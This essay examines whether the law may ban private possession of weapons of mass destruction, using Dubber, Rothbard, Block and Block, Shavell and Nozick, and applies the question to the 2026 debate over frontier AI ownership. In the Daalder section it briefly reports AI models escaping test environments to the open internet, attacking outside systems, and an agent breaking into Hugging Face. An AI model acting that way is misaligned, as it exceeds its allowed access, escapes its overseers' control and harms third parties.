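# Banning private possession of weapons of mass destruction and comparably dangerous technology

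## What a ban on private possession is, and why it is argued over now

A possession ban makes it an offence to have something, whether or not the holder has harmed or threatened anyone. The clearest examples are bans on weapons of mass destruction, a term that usually covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A private citizen who has a working atomic bomb is committing a crime even without using it, and hardly anyone thinks this is unjust. During 2026, politicians, columnists and policy writers have made the same argument about the most capable AI systems, which private companies build, own and sell access to. Agreeing that the bomb should be banned doesn't settle whether the argument applies to AI, because that depends on why the ban on the bomb is right.

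### Use, manufacture and possession

A government can ban the use, manufacture or possession of a dangerous object. Suppose a man has an old cannon in his barn. A ban on use makes him a criminal only if he fires it. A ban on manufacture stops foundries from casting new cannon, but he breaks no law if he inherited his. A ban on possession makes keeping the cannon a crime, even if he is peaceful and has never loaded it. Legislators often enact all three bans together, so it is easy to overlook that someone can support severe punishment for misuse without supporting punishment for possession.

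In *Policing Possession*, the legal scholar Markus Dubber (2001) laid out the steps between having a dangerous object and hurting somebody with it. The first is simple possession, which requires no plan to use the object. It is followed by possession with intent to use it, preparation, attempt, and use. Simple possession is a crime even though it is the step farthest from harm, while preparation, which is closer, is not a crime on Dubber's account. In some American states, prosecutors do not have to prove that the holder knew he had the object.

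He gives an example of how differently the law treats possessing a weapon and using one. Two armed men try to hijack a car. A passenger in the back seat spots a gun under the driver's seat, grabs it and shoots one of the hijackers in the leg. Self-defence clears the passenger of the assault, but he is still guilty of possessing the gun without a licence, because under New York law self-defence excuses using a weapon but not possessing it.

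Possession offences are unusual in that they punish people before any harm occurs, but they are common. Dubber counted 153 of them in New York law, and they accounted for one in every five prison or jail sentences in the state in 1998. Police there made 106,565 arrests for possession that year, and only 295 of those cases ended in a verdict from a judge or jury. Possession offences in other states cover items such as spearfishing equipment (Florida) and undersized catfish (Louisiana).

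Dubber thinks this is a disgrace. Policing of this kind, he writes, resembles the regulation of hazardous waste more than the punishment of crime. His complaint is strong when the item is a bag of marijuana, but the comparison is almost literally true of a canister of nerve agent, and a rule that aims to remove the hazard, whatever the character of the person who has it, looks much more sensible there. His figures come from drug and gun cases and provide little evidence about bombs, but they do support the worry that police and prosecutors will extend their use of an offence that is easy to detect and prove.

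### Four ways to treat a dangerous thing

"Ban private ownership" sounds like one policy. It could be any of three, and a fourth arrangement is to have no ban at all.

| Regime | Who may have the thing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free ownership | Anyone | Kitchen knives |
| Licensed possession | Private parties with official permission, under inspection | Reactor fuel at American power companies |
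| State monopoly | Only the government may own it | American nuclear weapons |
| Universal ban | Nobody, governments included | Chemical weapons, under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 |

Some of the boundaries between these categories are unclear. A licensing system includes a ban on possession without a licence, and if no company could meet the licence conditions, it is in effect a complete ban. A state monopoly on ownership can still leave private firms plenty of work. Contractors run American warhead plants, for example, but the government owns the warheads. A universal ban binds governments as well as private parties, but it need not bind every government. A handful of states have stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty.

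Under a licence, the company keeps the technology, profits from it and accepts inspections. Under a state monopoly, the company loses it to the state, which also commands the army. Under a universal ban, nobody may keep it. A state monopoly may satisfy someone who mainly fears terrorism, but someone who mainly fears tyranny may think it the worst of the four options.

### The argument in premises

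Stripped down, the case for a ban goes like this:

1. Some things are too destructive for any private person or company to own.
2. Technology X is one of those things.
3. So the law may forbid private ownership of X.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. The difficulties are all in what the sentences mean and whether they are true.

The example of a weapon that could destroy the planet makes it seem obvious that some things are too destructive for private possession (premise 1), but such an extreme example may show very little about where the line falls or which property of a weapon puts it over the line. Supporters of a ban also have to explain why punishing misuse afterwards would not be enough. A critic could accept that a weapon is terribly destructive and still say that the law should punish the people who misuse it and leave the others alone.

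Whether a given technology belongs in the class (premise 2) is mostly a factual question. For AI, the answer depends on how closely an advanced system resembles something like enriched uranium in how destructive and scarce it is, and how easy it is to copy or find. Existing laws on uranium, pathogens, chemical agents and heavy weapons help with both premises, because they show what legislators put in the class and which of the regimes they chose.

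The terms "private", "ownership of X" and "may" in the conclusion also raise problems. If a thing is too dangerous for a company because its owner could kill millions or overpower everyone else, a supporter of state monopoly has to explain why a government should be an exception. For AI, "ownership of X" might mean training a system, keeping it, running it, or having some particular capability, and a ban on each would apply to different people. Even if a legislature may forbid something, it can still have good reasons not to.

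### The quarrel over AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies make. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). To extend the cannon example, training a model is manufacture, keeping the weights is possession, and running the model is use. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models are about as close to unrestricted ownership as the technology gets.

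Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, made the argument bluntly at the start of August 2026 in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* He accuses governments of a double standard. No private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon, and the United States was at the time fighting a war to keep even a state, Iran, from building one. Yet private companies develop AI almost without regulation while their own leaders describe it as a threat to humanity. Daalder could point to recent incidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just disclosed that its models had reached the open internet during tests on three occasions and attacked outside companies' systems. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

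He attributes the double standard to fear of losing. Each company expects a less careful rival to overtake it if it slows down, and the US government expects the same of China. He therefore gives up on voluntary restraint. He suggests, while admitting it sounds outlandish, that the European Union should buy Anthropic, and he ends by calling for global regulation and government ownership.

Daalder somewhat overstates how lax things are. California, New York and Illinois had all passed transparency laws for AI developers by then, though requiring disclosure is much weaker than requiring permission. A bigger problem is that his comparisons support different regimes. Nuclear weapons are a model for state monopoly. But he also appeals to civilian nuclear technology, which operates under licensing and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, and to medicines, which companies own but may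 sell only after years of trials. Taken at face value, these last two examples support licensed possession, and he needs a further argument to justify a government buying the company.

Daalder's essay relies heavily on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom it presents as comparing his own product to nuclear material. Amodei does make the comparison, but more cautiously than Daalder's closing lines suggest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the strongest systems look "less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials". For now he prefers to compare AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if they are badly designed or run. He warns against getting ahead of the evidence. He mentions severe biological risks, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders,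 as an example of what might call for harsher rules.

His remedy is consistent with the airplane comparison. Models above a threshold of training compute would go to a qualified third party for tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block a model's release. The plan is fairly demanding, but it would not make it an offence for the company to keep the weights of a model that failed. By September Amodei was telling CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), "We need to slow down", which again is a demand about pace, not ownership.

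Amodei wrote of nuclear materials, whereas Daalder ends by speaking of a weapon. Private companies can own enriched uranium under licence but cannot own a warhead, so even if the day Amodei describes arrives, his comparison would not by itself justify government ownership. Elsewhere in the essay he does liken AI to nuclear weapons, but there he is describing how thoroughly it will reshape relations between states, not who should be allowed to have it. He doubts that either governments or companies can safely be trusted with AI on their own. He had some experience of the problem by then, because in February the Defense Secretary had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over its refusal to permit domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* recounts.

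Others have since used the same image. In a New York Times column that DT Next (2026) reprinted as *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World's Weirdest Men?*, David French asks readers to imagine the early Cold War with the whole American arsenal under the control of the heads of Lockheed, Boeing, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. He wants the instruments of destruction kept under democratic control, but the image doesn't make clear whether he wants a licensing board or a nationalised industry.

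The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls for public licensing of frontier AI before Anthropic sells shares to the public. It argues that society tolerates limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put in, because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay for the damage a company does. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves warn about, so it concludes that the control has to come beforehand.

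Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, also favour public ownership, but for reasons that hardly depend on the premises above. They want models that serve democratic values instead of corporate profits, and they see the companies' failure in the markets as the opportunity. A person can therefore favour nationalising AI without thinking it especially dangerous. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona goes further and wants Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If the ban also bound governments, it would be the AI equivalent of the rule on chemical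 weapons.

Opponents mostly dispute premise 2. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials found in particular places, while a trained model is software that people can copy without limit. Daalder sees much the same difference, granting that bombs need fissile material and visible industrial plant while the barriers around AI are falling, and he concludes that governments must hurry. But as those barriers fall, a ban on possession would become harder to enforce.

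In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects that every big technological revolution brings calls for central management or government ownership in the name of safety, and that AI is only the latest. This history is a fair reason to distrust the alarm about AI, but a weaker reason to dismiss it. The printing press and the internet are a guide to AI only if AI is the same sort of technology, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

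In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) is more exact about where he disagrees with people like Daalder. He wants AI capabilities spread widely, partly so that defenders can secure their own systems. He regards concentrated power as the greatest risk, including the power that safety measures would give whoever enforces them. Asked what would change his mind, he said a world in which one AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

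## What the example of a planet-destroying weapon shows

Naam concedes that one sufficiently dangerous model would change his mind. People make much the same concession about weapons, and the quickest way to get it is to ask whether a private citizen should be free to own a Death Star, so long as he never fires it. The Death Star is the moon-sized space station in the *Star Wars* films that destroys an inhabited planet with one shot.

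Almost nobody thinks a private person should be allowed to own a Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in the Star Wars films. This fictional example rules out objections that an opponent of a ban could raise about real technologies. Enriched uranium fuels power stations, a small nuclear bomb might destroy an army base without harming the nearest town, and people can doubt that a new technology is dangerous at all. An opponent can therefore argue about usefulness, tolerable damage or unproven danger without addressing whether ownership has limits. The Death Star has no peaceful use, can't do limited damage, and is undoubtedly dangerous. Anyone who still opposes a ban seems committed to the view that a peaceful owner may keep anything at all.

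That view is a claim about every possible object, so one counterexample refutes it, even a fictional one. The Death Star establishes only premise 1 of the argument for a ban, that some things are too destructive for private owners. It doesn't support premise 2, that a given technology is one of them. Similarly, everybody agrees that 300 miles an hour is too fast to drive past a school, which shows that there should be a speed limit but doesn't help in choosing between 20 and 30.

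The Death Star also can't show which property of a weapon justifies a ban, because it has several that each might. It kills billions, it can't spare the innocent, it has no civilian use, and its owner could dictate terms to any government. If the number of deaths justifies the ban, then the ban should cover only things that kill on a comparable scale. If the owner's power over governments justifies it, then the ban might also cover a machine that blows nothing up, which is how some people think of advanced AI. If the lack of a civilian use justifies it, then the ban would not cover enriched uranium or nearly anything else a company would want to own.

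In the Star Wars films, the Death Star is built and owned by a government, the Galactic Empire. One of its governors fires the weapon at a peaceful planet to frighten others into obedience. If the story is treated as a guide to who should hold a superweapon (a weapon that could destroy a society or a planet, or overpower a state), it gives more reason to worry about governments than about private individuals.

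The real record is similar. The Center for a Stateless Society, an anarchist think tank, complains that people constantly raise "private nukes" as an objection to anarchism. It argues that only a state, or a company working for one, is likely to have the money and motive to build a nuclear weapon, and that a government dropped the only two used in war. It is right about the history. It also claims that private holders would mostly use a bomb to put pressure on a state, and so would have less reason to use one if there were no states. This is less convincing, because a doomsday cult might use a bomb even without a government to target. Still, the Death Star example leads more readily to the conclusion that nobody should have such a weapon than to the conclusion that only the government should.

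### Rothbard and the weapon nobody can aim

Libertarians who want no government at all should find a ban hardest to accept. Their best-known theorist, the economist Murray Rothbard, regarded even taxation as aggression. In *War, Peace, and the State*, Rothbard (1963) starts from the rule that nobody may use or threaten violence against another person or his property, except in defence against an aggressor. The rule protects bystanders absolutely. If Smith steals from Jones, Jones may chase him but may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to stop him. If Jones does, he is at least as much a criminal as Smith.

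Rothbard then applies the rule to weapons. Conservatives often told him that a nuclear bomb differs from older weapons only in degree. He answers that the difference is very big when the degree is a number of lives, and that the weapons also differ in kind. An archer or a rifleman can choose to hit only the criminal. Nobody can do that with a nuclear bomb, except in the very rare case of a vast territory inhabited entirely by criminals. He concludes that using such a weapon, or threatening to, is a crime with no possible justification. He also rejects the old saying that the will to use arms matters and the arms themselves do not, condemns the very existence of these weapons, and calls nuclear disarmament the highest political good.

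The case for a possession ban depends on the step from saying the bomb has no rightful use to saying nobody may own it, and Rothbard takes that step quickly. If the bomb has no rightful use, confiscating it deprives its owner of nothing legitimate. But that doesn't show that he has attacked or threatened anyone by keeping it in a cellar, and Rothbard elsewhere requires an overt act of aggression before the law may be used against anyone.

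In *Dad's Nuke*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Farrell (2004) asked serious anarcho-libertarians whether individuals should be able to own nuclear weapons. One of them, Nicholas Weininger, suggested a way to distinguish nuclear weapons from guns in the comments. Libertarians let people own guns but mostly don't let them wave guns at strangers. On this view, a nuclear bomb, unlike a gun in a drawer, points at everyone in its blast radius for as long as it exists, so having one amounts to brandishing it.

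Weininger said he wasn't sure he accepted this, and there is reason to hesitate. Brandishing frightens people because it shows them what the owner may do next, but people can't be frightened by a bomb they don't know about. A secret bomb harms its neighbours by putting them at risk. A follower of Rothbard would have trouble justifying a ban on that basis, because cars and kitchen knives impose risk too.

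Farrell raised a different objection, that armies have small battlefield bombs they can presumably aim rather well. Weininger replied that the test is whether anyone could possibly use the weapon in defence without hurting bystanders, and that at least some nuclear weapons arguably fail this test. He claims much less than Rothbard, who puts even conventional bombs dropped from aircraft in the same class as nuclear ones. Supporters of this seemingly clear principle can't agree whether it covers a small nuclear shell or an ordinary bomber.

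The argument has gaps, but it doesn't justify state possession of nuclear weapons. Rothbard had governments chiefly in mind. He points out that a government can't use nuclear weapons against rebels at home without destroying itself too, so they can be used fully only in wars between states. In effect, he wants a universal ban. Many libertarians would disagree with him. Mises Daily's *The Justice and Prudence of War* (2006) describes views ranging from Leonard Peikoff's defence of using nuclear weapons against civilian targets to Robert LeFevre's rejection of all violence, even in self-defence.

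### Bombs on Jupiter

The economist Walter Block and the computer scientist Matthew Block turned Rothbard's remark about aiming into a formal test. In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Block and Block (2000) ask whether an owner could use a weapon purely in defence, with all the physical harm falling on the people he aims at. Pistols, machine guns, bazookas, howitzers, tanks, battleships and jet fighters pass. A hydrogen bomb on Earth fails because it would unavoidably harm innocent people. A weapon can pass even if it is inaccurate in practice, as long as somebody could in principle aim it.

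Because the answer depends on who is nearby, Block and Block argue that the legal limit should vary with population density. If anyone could measure the power of a weapon (P) and the density of the population (D), the boundary between legal and illegal would be the curve P × D = k, where k is a constant. In a place twice as crowded, the legal limit on a weapon's power would be half as high. They don't claim that anyone can measure this, and they argue mostly from examples.

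| Place | What an owner may keep |
|---|---|
| Open space | About as many hydrogen bombs as he likes |
| Jupiter, with 1,000 people evenly spread | An atom bomb in the basement |
| The Sahara or Antarctica | Conceivably a "clean" atom bomb or a great deal of TNT |
| Earth in general | Ordinary weapons, but no nuclear bombs |
| A world as crowded as a packed phone booth | No pistols, and perhaps no knives |

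The thousand people on Jupiter would have about 60 million square kilometres each, which is more than the whole of Asia, so it's easy to agree that a bomb in a basement there would bother nobody. Block and Block doubt that anyone could justify a bomb with fallout on Earth, even in a desert, because at least a few innocent people would suffer. But they don't entirely rule out private nuclear weapons on Earth. In a footnote, they allow an extremely small tactical weapon in the Sahara or Nevada desert, or underground, if it could go off without violating anyone's rights.

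Block and Block's conclusions about space matter more, because a planet-destroying weapon would presumably be kept there. They imagine someone using hydrogen bombs to break up a meteor on its way to Earth, or to fight hostile aliens on another planet. Because these uses are defensive, and Block and Block insist that their philosophy should ideally hold in all possible universes, they decide that the law can't ban hydrogen bombs as such. They then consider a "doomsday" device able to blow up the entire Earth, and conclude that keeping one is an offence on Earth but not in the vastness of space.

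Block and Block hold that property rights have limits, but that those limits depend on where the property is. On their view, a person may own a Death Star if it is kept far enough away from everybody. The Death Star example was supposed to make this reply impossible.

However, a Death Star can travel to where people live. Block and Block discuss a similar problem, in which a man keeps a hydrogen bomb in his city basement and says it is for meteors. They answer that he must also own the means to launch it into space, which costs billions and so keeps bombs out of most basements. But a rocket that can carry a bomb to a meteor can probably carry one to a city, so the equipment that makes his ownership legitimate also means that his distance from other people does not protect them. The cost is also not much of a barrier to a rich company, and SpaceX already launches probes to other planets. Block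 and Block admit that the problem may return if most people can one day afford such rockets, and hope that defences will have improved by then.

They also consider an art lover who wants to keep a live hydrogen bomb in the city purely to contemplate it. They conclude that he may have the empty casing but not the bomb, even though he means no harm. If an actor rehearsing a part runs at a stranger with a rubber knife, yelling "Kill!", and the stranger shoots him, the stranger has acted in self-defence, because self-defence depends on how the threat reasonably looked to him. Whether the bomb is a threat likewise depends on how it reasonably looks to the neighbours, not to its owner.

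Yet Block and Block would let private parties own nuclear power stations, aircraft and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses, because these aren't weapons. An accident at any of them could kill people who never agreed to the risk, and a virus laboratory might kill more people than most bombs could. So a libertarian can accept everything Block and Block say about the bomb without conceding anything about dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and destructive uses. Anyone who wants to use the argument about the bomb against an AI company has to show that its models are weapons, or find a principle that also covers things that aren't.

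### A farmer with nuclear weapons

Fiction can make private nuclear weapons look good, too. In Vernor Vinge's 1985 novella "The Ungoverned", Kansas has no government, and people buy protection from competing companies. The army of the Republic of New Mexico invades. Grossberg writes in *Smart self-defense in anarcho-capitalist society* that the invaders blunder because they don't understand how dangerous one Kansas farmer can be. The farmer has spent three years stockpiling military weapons, including nuclear ones.

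Farrell took an argument from the story, though he didn't accept it himself. A society without a government will have neighbours with governments and armies, and one of them may eventually invade. Rifles won't stop an army, so if people want to stay free, some of them may need weapons that can deter a state. Private nuclear weapons then become a necessary defence against tyranny. This is a better case for private bombs than the art lover's, because it gives a purpose that rifles can't serve. An invading army on an empty prairie is also about as close as any real target will come to Rothbard's territory full of criminals.

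Commenters criticised the story itself. Jonathan Wilde pointed out that none of the legal services in Vinge's Kansas, which are private firms whose rules customers agree to follow, allows nuclear weapons. The story's anarchists therefore have their own possession ban, which the farmer has broken. Charlie Stross, a science fiction writer, objected that Vinge's characters have "bobbles", impenetrable force fields that stop even a nuclear blast, so they have little reason to worry about a neighbour's bomb. A commenter called Carlos complained that an author always rigs the argument, and compared the exercise to settling steroid policy by asking whether the Hulk is stronger than Superman.

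That complaint applies to Vinge but mostly not to the Death Star. The Death Star can refute a claim about all possible objects, because any possible object can serve as a counterexample. But whether private bombs would protect freedom depends on how many people would have them, what defences would exist and what the owners would be like, and a novelist makes those things up. The complaint also applies to anyone who argues directly from the Death Star to a ban on some real technology.

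In a comment on Farrell's post, Robin Green imagined a world with 10,000 homicidal maniacs, each with a bomb that kills a million people. That adds up to 10 billion deaths, which is more people than there are. Even two such maniacs would be a calamity. Green invented the numbers, but the calculation shows a problem that Rothbard's point about aiming leaves out. When a great many people hold a weapon like this, the few worst holders decide what happens, even if nearly all the holders are sensible. Another commenter added that deterrence works only on people who put their own survival first, and many don't.

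This gives a reason to treat private holders differently from states, if only because there are far fewer states. Micha Ghertner asked in the same thread what makes a state a more responsible owner than a private security firm. Someone replied that a state probably has to convince more people before anyone launches.

### The McBombalds Corporation

Erik Torenberg created his example for the debate over AI. He wrote *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) in March, soon after Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Secretary over surveillance and autonomous weapons. He works at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial stake in how the government treats them.

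He asks the reader to imagine being President Truman in mid-1945. American forces have just taken Okinawa with heavy losses, and they must next invade Japan, with projected casualties in the millions. Then J. Robert Oppenheimer telephones. In this version of history, he runs the McBombalds Corporation, a venture-backed company that specialises in drive-through fast food and weapons. The company has just tested an atomic bomb at its Los Alamos headquarters and has two more ready.

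Truman offers to buy the bombs. Oppenheimer replies that his board isn't comfortable with dropping them on Japanese cities. McBombalds is willing to demonstrate one somewhere uninhabited and to ship a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population centre. The company will keep its own arsenal and the power to disable the switch, and Oppenheimer assures the president that its executives can be trusted.

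Torenberg says the right response isn't obvious, but he argues that if AI is what Anthropic believes it is, Americans are already living in the McBombalds world, and the only choice left is whom to trust with the weapon's military use. He says critics of the government must explain why somebody else deserves that power.

The McBombalds example improves on the Death Star by including both a private owner and an elected government. It also supports a ban for a reason that has little to do with explosions. The company's board can impose a restriction on a president in the middle of a war, with no vote or law behind it. That is disturbing even though McBombalds isn't planning to bomb anyone and many readers will prefer its restriction, which is more humane than what Truman actually did. The same worry would apply to anything that gave its owner a veto over national policy, whether or not it could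 kill people.

But Torenberg rigs his example too. A McBombalds bomb does one thing, and the government is the only sensible customer, whereas Anthropic's models write software and answer questions for the public, and the dispute was about two uses among thousands. The example also works only if AI belongs in the class of superweapons, and it provides no evidence that AI does. Torenberg writes that Amodei thinks of AI as akin to a nuclear weapon, then adds that it's a bit more complicated than that. He is right to add this, since Amodei keeps the nuclear comparison for later systems.

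The example isn't a strong argument for a possession ban either. Truman's difficulty would go away if the government had its own bombs, or if a law required McBombalds to sell without conditions, and in both cases the company could keep its arsenal. Readers who think no company should have one already held that view before they read the example. Rothbard would have immediately chosen that nobody have the weapon, but Torenberg leaves out that option because he thinks it is too late for it.

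### From the bomb to the rifle

Some people accept that no private person should own a planet-destroying weapon but still don't want a law against it, because they expect the ban to be extended to ordinary weapons. They reason that if the state may take a bomb from a man who has hurt nobody, it could take his rifle on the same grounds.

This worry has a decent logical answer. Block and Block respond to the reverse slippery slope, the argument that if a pistol is harmless in a drawer, then so is a rifle, a tank and eventually a nuclear bomb. Their reply works in both directions. The owner of a rifle can confine the harm to an attacker, but the owner of a nuclear bomb in a city can't, so a rule based on that difference can forbid the bomb without forbidding the rifle. The same rule would forbid pistols in the phone-booth world, but only because firing one there would harm bystanders.

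The boundary of what counts as a weapon is certainly blurry. Block and Block ask about a bomb whose trigger is a mile away from the rest of it, then a hundred yards, then an inch, and they admit that they have no real solution. A law that forbids the parts of a bomb as well as the bomb seems to end up outlawing stockpiles of copper, zinc and uranium, which they call absurd, though governments do restrict uranium to some extent. They fall back on the judgment of a reasonable person. This is a better answer than it sounds, because people can apply a distinction without an exact boundary, as drivers do when they turn on their headlights at dusk.

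In the debate under Farrell's post, Bill Carone suggested another place to draw the line. He said most theories of rights make an exception for catastrophes, so planet-destroying cases can have their own rules without changing the rules for ordinary cases. He acknowledged that someone then has to define a catastrophe.

The worry is harder to dismiss as a prediction about politics. Dubber's 153 possession offences in New York suggest that legislators like this kind of law. In the Crooked Timber debate, Thomas Nephew was pleased that the reasoning about bombs pointed towards a ban on rapid-fire assault weapons, so gun owners are right that some people want to extend it to guns. But American law has kept nuclear weapons out of private hands since the 1940s, and Americans can still buy rifles. Britain banned most handguns in 1997 because of the school shooting at Dunblane, not because of a rule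 about bigger weapons.

American rifles are unusually well protected, by a constitutional amendment and by millions of voters who own rifles. A new technology may have neither protection. Its owners would then depend on how carefully the legislature had defined what it was banning, and "as dangerous as the Death Star" is not a usable definition.

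## Why punishing misuse afterwards may not be enough

Even if a legislature defined perfectly what it was banning, an owner could still object that he has hurt nobody. The police can arrest him if he threatens someone, and the courts can make him pay for any damage. The law lets people own most dangerous property, including cars and kitchen knives, and punishes them only if they misuse it. A supporter of a ban therefore has to explain why that approach would fail for a bomb.

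### Waiting for an overt act

Rothbard condemned the existence of nuclear weapons, but his rule for self-defence is also the best argument for letting people own them. *The Right to Self-Defense*, an excerpt from his book *The Ethics of Liberty* published by Mises Daily, holds that people may use violence only against an actual or directly threatened attack on a person or his property. The threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct", and the attacker must have begun an overt act. A robber who pulls out a gun and demands a wallet has begun one even if he never touches his victim, but shooting a man across the street because he looks angry would be a crime. Anyone who uses force has to prove that the aggression had begun. Rothbard therefore thinks that everyone has an absolute right to bear arms, and that the crime is attacking or threatening people with them.

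Rothbard worries about what governments could do under a looser rule. Supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s argued that alcohol made people more likely to commit crimes, so banning it was a kind of self-defence. By the same reasoning, he says, a government could claim that people who don't take vitamins become irritable and commit more crimes, and could force everybody to take vitamins every day. In another passage, which Econlib quotes, he says that outlawing things because they might lead to crime would better justify locking up all teenage males. This is a good point, because teenage boys do commit more than their share of crimes, but nobody thinks that justifies jailing a boy who has done nothing.

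However, waiting does fairly limited harm in all of these examples. If the police wait until a drunk throws a punch, he may hurt one person before they stop him. The overt-act rule works because there is usually time to stop an attack between its start and the worst of the harm. With weapons of mass destruction, the attack may be over before anyone can defend themselves. The owner of an atomic bomb may commit his first overt act by pressing the button. Someone who releases a virus may commit his first overt act unseen, and the first patients may not fall ill for days.

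Rothbard does allow the police to use force on a suspect before they have proved his guilt, but if the suspect turns out to be innocent, they are criminals themselves. The same rule would presumably apply to a neighbour who broke into a cellar to seize a bomb. He would be a criminal if the owner had no plan to use the bomb, or hadn't made up his mind, so few people would want to take the risk.

A defender of the overt-act rule can reply that the police needn't wait for an explosion. Conspiracy and attempt are already crimes, and an informer can expose a plot months in advance. There are also rules milder than a ban, such as John Stuart Mill's proposal that sellers of poison keep a register of buyers. The remaining disagreement is whether some things are so dangerous that catching plotters, suing owners and punishing attackers would still leave too much risk.

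### Where lawsuits fail

Economists have studied a similar question about factories and chemicals. Under liability, people may do as they like but must pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a good reason to be careful if they expect to pay for all of it. Under safety regulation, officials set rules in advance, and a possession ban is about the bluntest rule they could set.

The best-known comparison of liability after harm with regulation beforehand is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). It identifies four things that determine which system works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether he would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run.

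The case for liability is stronger when private parties know more than the government about the risks and benefits of what they do. A factory owner usually knows better than an inspector whether a new safety valve is worth its price, and if he has to pay for accidents, he will use what he knows. This argument is weak for a privately owned hydrogen bomb. Officials can see that the bomb is dangerous without knowing much about it, and its owner has no peaceful use for it that they might undervalue. The argument is much stronger for a company with a virus laboratory, because its scientists may understand both the danger and the benefits better than anyone in the government does.

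Liability fails most badly when those responsible can't pay for the damage they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls people and firms "judgment-proof" if they can't fully pay what a court finds they owe. Suppose a company worth $10 billion keeps something that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. If it cares only about money, it won't spend $20 million a year on a precaution that would remove the danger entirely, even though the precaution would prevent fifty times that much in expected damage.

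The company will also be too willing to keep the thing. Shavell (2005) points out that people with too few assets to cover the possible harm engage in a risky activity too often, whereas people with enough assets make the right choice about both whether to engage in it and how careful to be. In the example, the company gains from keeping the thing if it brings in more than $10 million a year, although it costs everybody else about $1 billion.

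Prison doesn't solve the problem. A person can serve only one lifetime in prison, so the law can hardly punish someone who kills a million people more severely than someone who kills two. If the killer dies in the attack, the law can't punish him at all. The threat of prison may make a company's executives more careful, but mostly about risks they expect to come to light while they are still around.

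An attacker may also avoid a lawsuit because nobody can show that he was responsible. Investigators may never agree on where an outbreak began. Many of the people with a claim may be dead, and a bomb that destroys a capital city may also destroy the courts that would hear their claims.

Liability is normally cheaper to run than inspection, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while inspectors must be paid every year. For dangerous technology, the expense of inspection depends on what has to be inspected. Monitoring a few large plants is cheap compared with the loss of a city, but searching every garage in the country would be expensive even by that standard and would seriously invade people's privacy.

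Shavell concludes that the government should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. Licensing is also a direct constraint, so this conclusion alone isn't an argument for banning possession. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that neither regulation nor liability alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators know too little and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. Using both is generally better. A company licensed to keep a deadly virus should therefore still have to pay for the harm if the virus escapes.

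### Nozick on fear and compensation

Many libertarians won't accept a cost-benefit calculation as a reason to take someone's property. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended a minimal state, tried to explain within a theory of individual rights why a society may forbid anything at all. He was partly answering Rothbard. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) quotes Nozick's acknowledgment that a long conversation with Rothbard got him interested in anarchism.

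In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes a person's rights as a boundary around him. He asks why crossing that boundary should ever be forbidden if whoever crosses it compensates the victim afterwards. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if nothing had happened. Forbidding an act means imposing a penalty in addition to compensation.

One reason for a penalty is that wrongdoers often escape. Nozick writes *p* for the chance of being caught and *G* for the gain from the act. A wrongdoer who is caught pays compensation (*C*), suffers the distress of arrest and trial (*D*), and covers the cost of catching and trying him (*E*). The prospects for deterrence are poor when

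*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Suppose a thief stands to gain $10,000 and has a 20% chance of being caught. If caught, he pays $10,000 in compensation, suffers distress equivalent to $2,000, and owes $3,000 in costs. His expected loss is 0.2 × $15,000 = $3,000, and his expected gain is 0.8 × $10,000 = $8,000. An extra penalty of $10,000 would raise his expected loss only to $5,000, which is still less than his expected gain. For a mass killing, the expected loss is limited because the killer has only so much money and one life, but the expected gain may be unlimited if he belongs to a cult that wants the world to end.

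Nozick also observes that a "cross and pay" rule in practice forbids any injury that nobody can compensate for, such as death. So the rule doesn't allow the use of a nuclear weapon, however rich the owner is.

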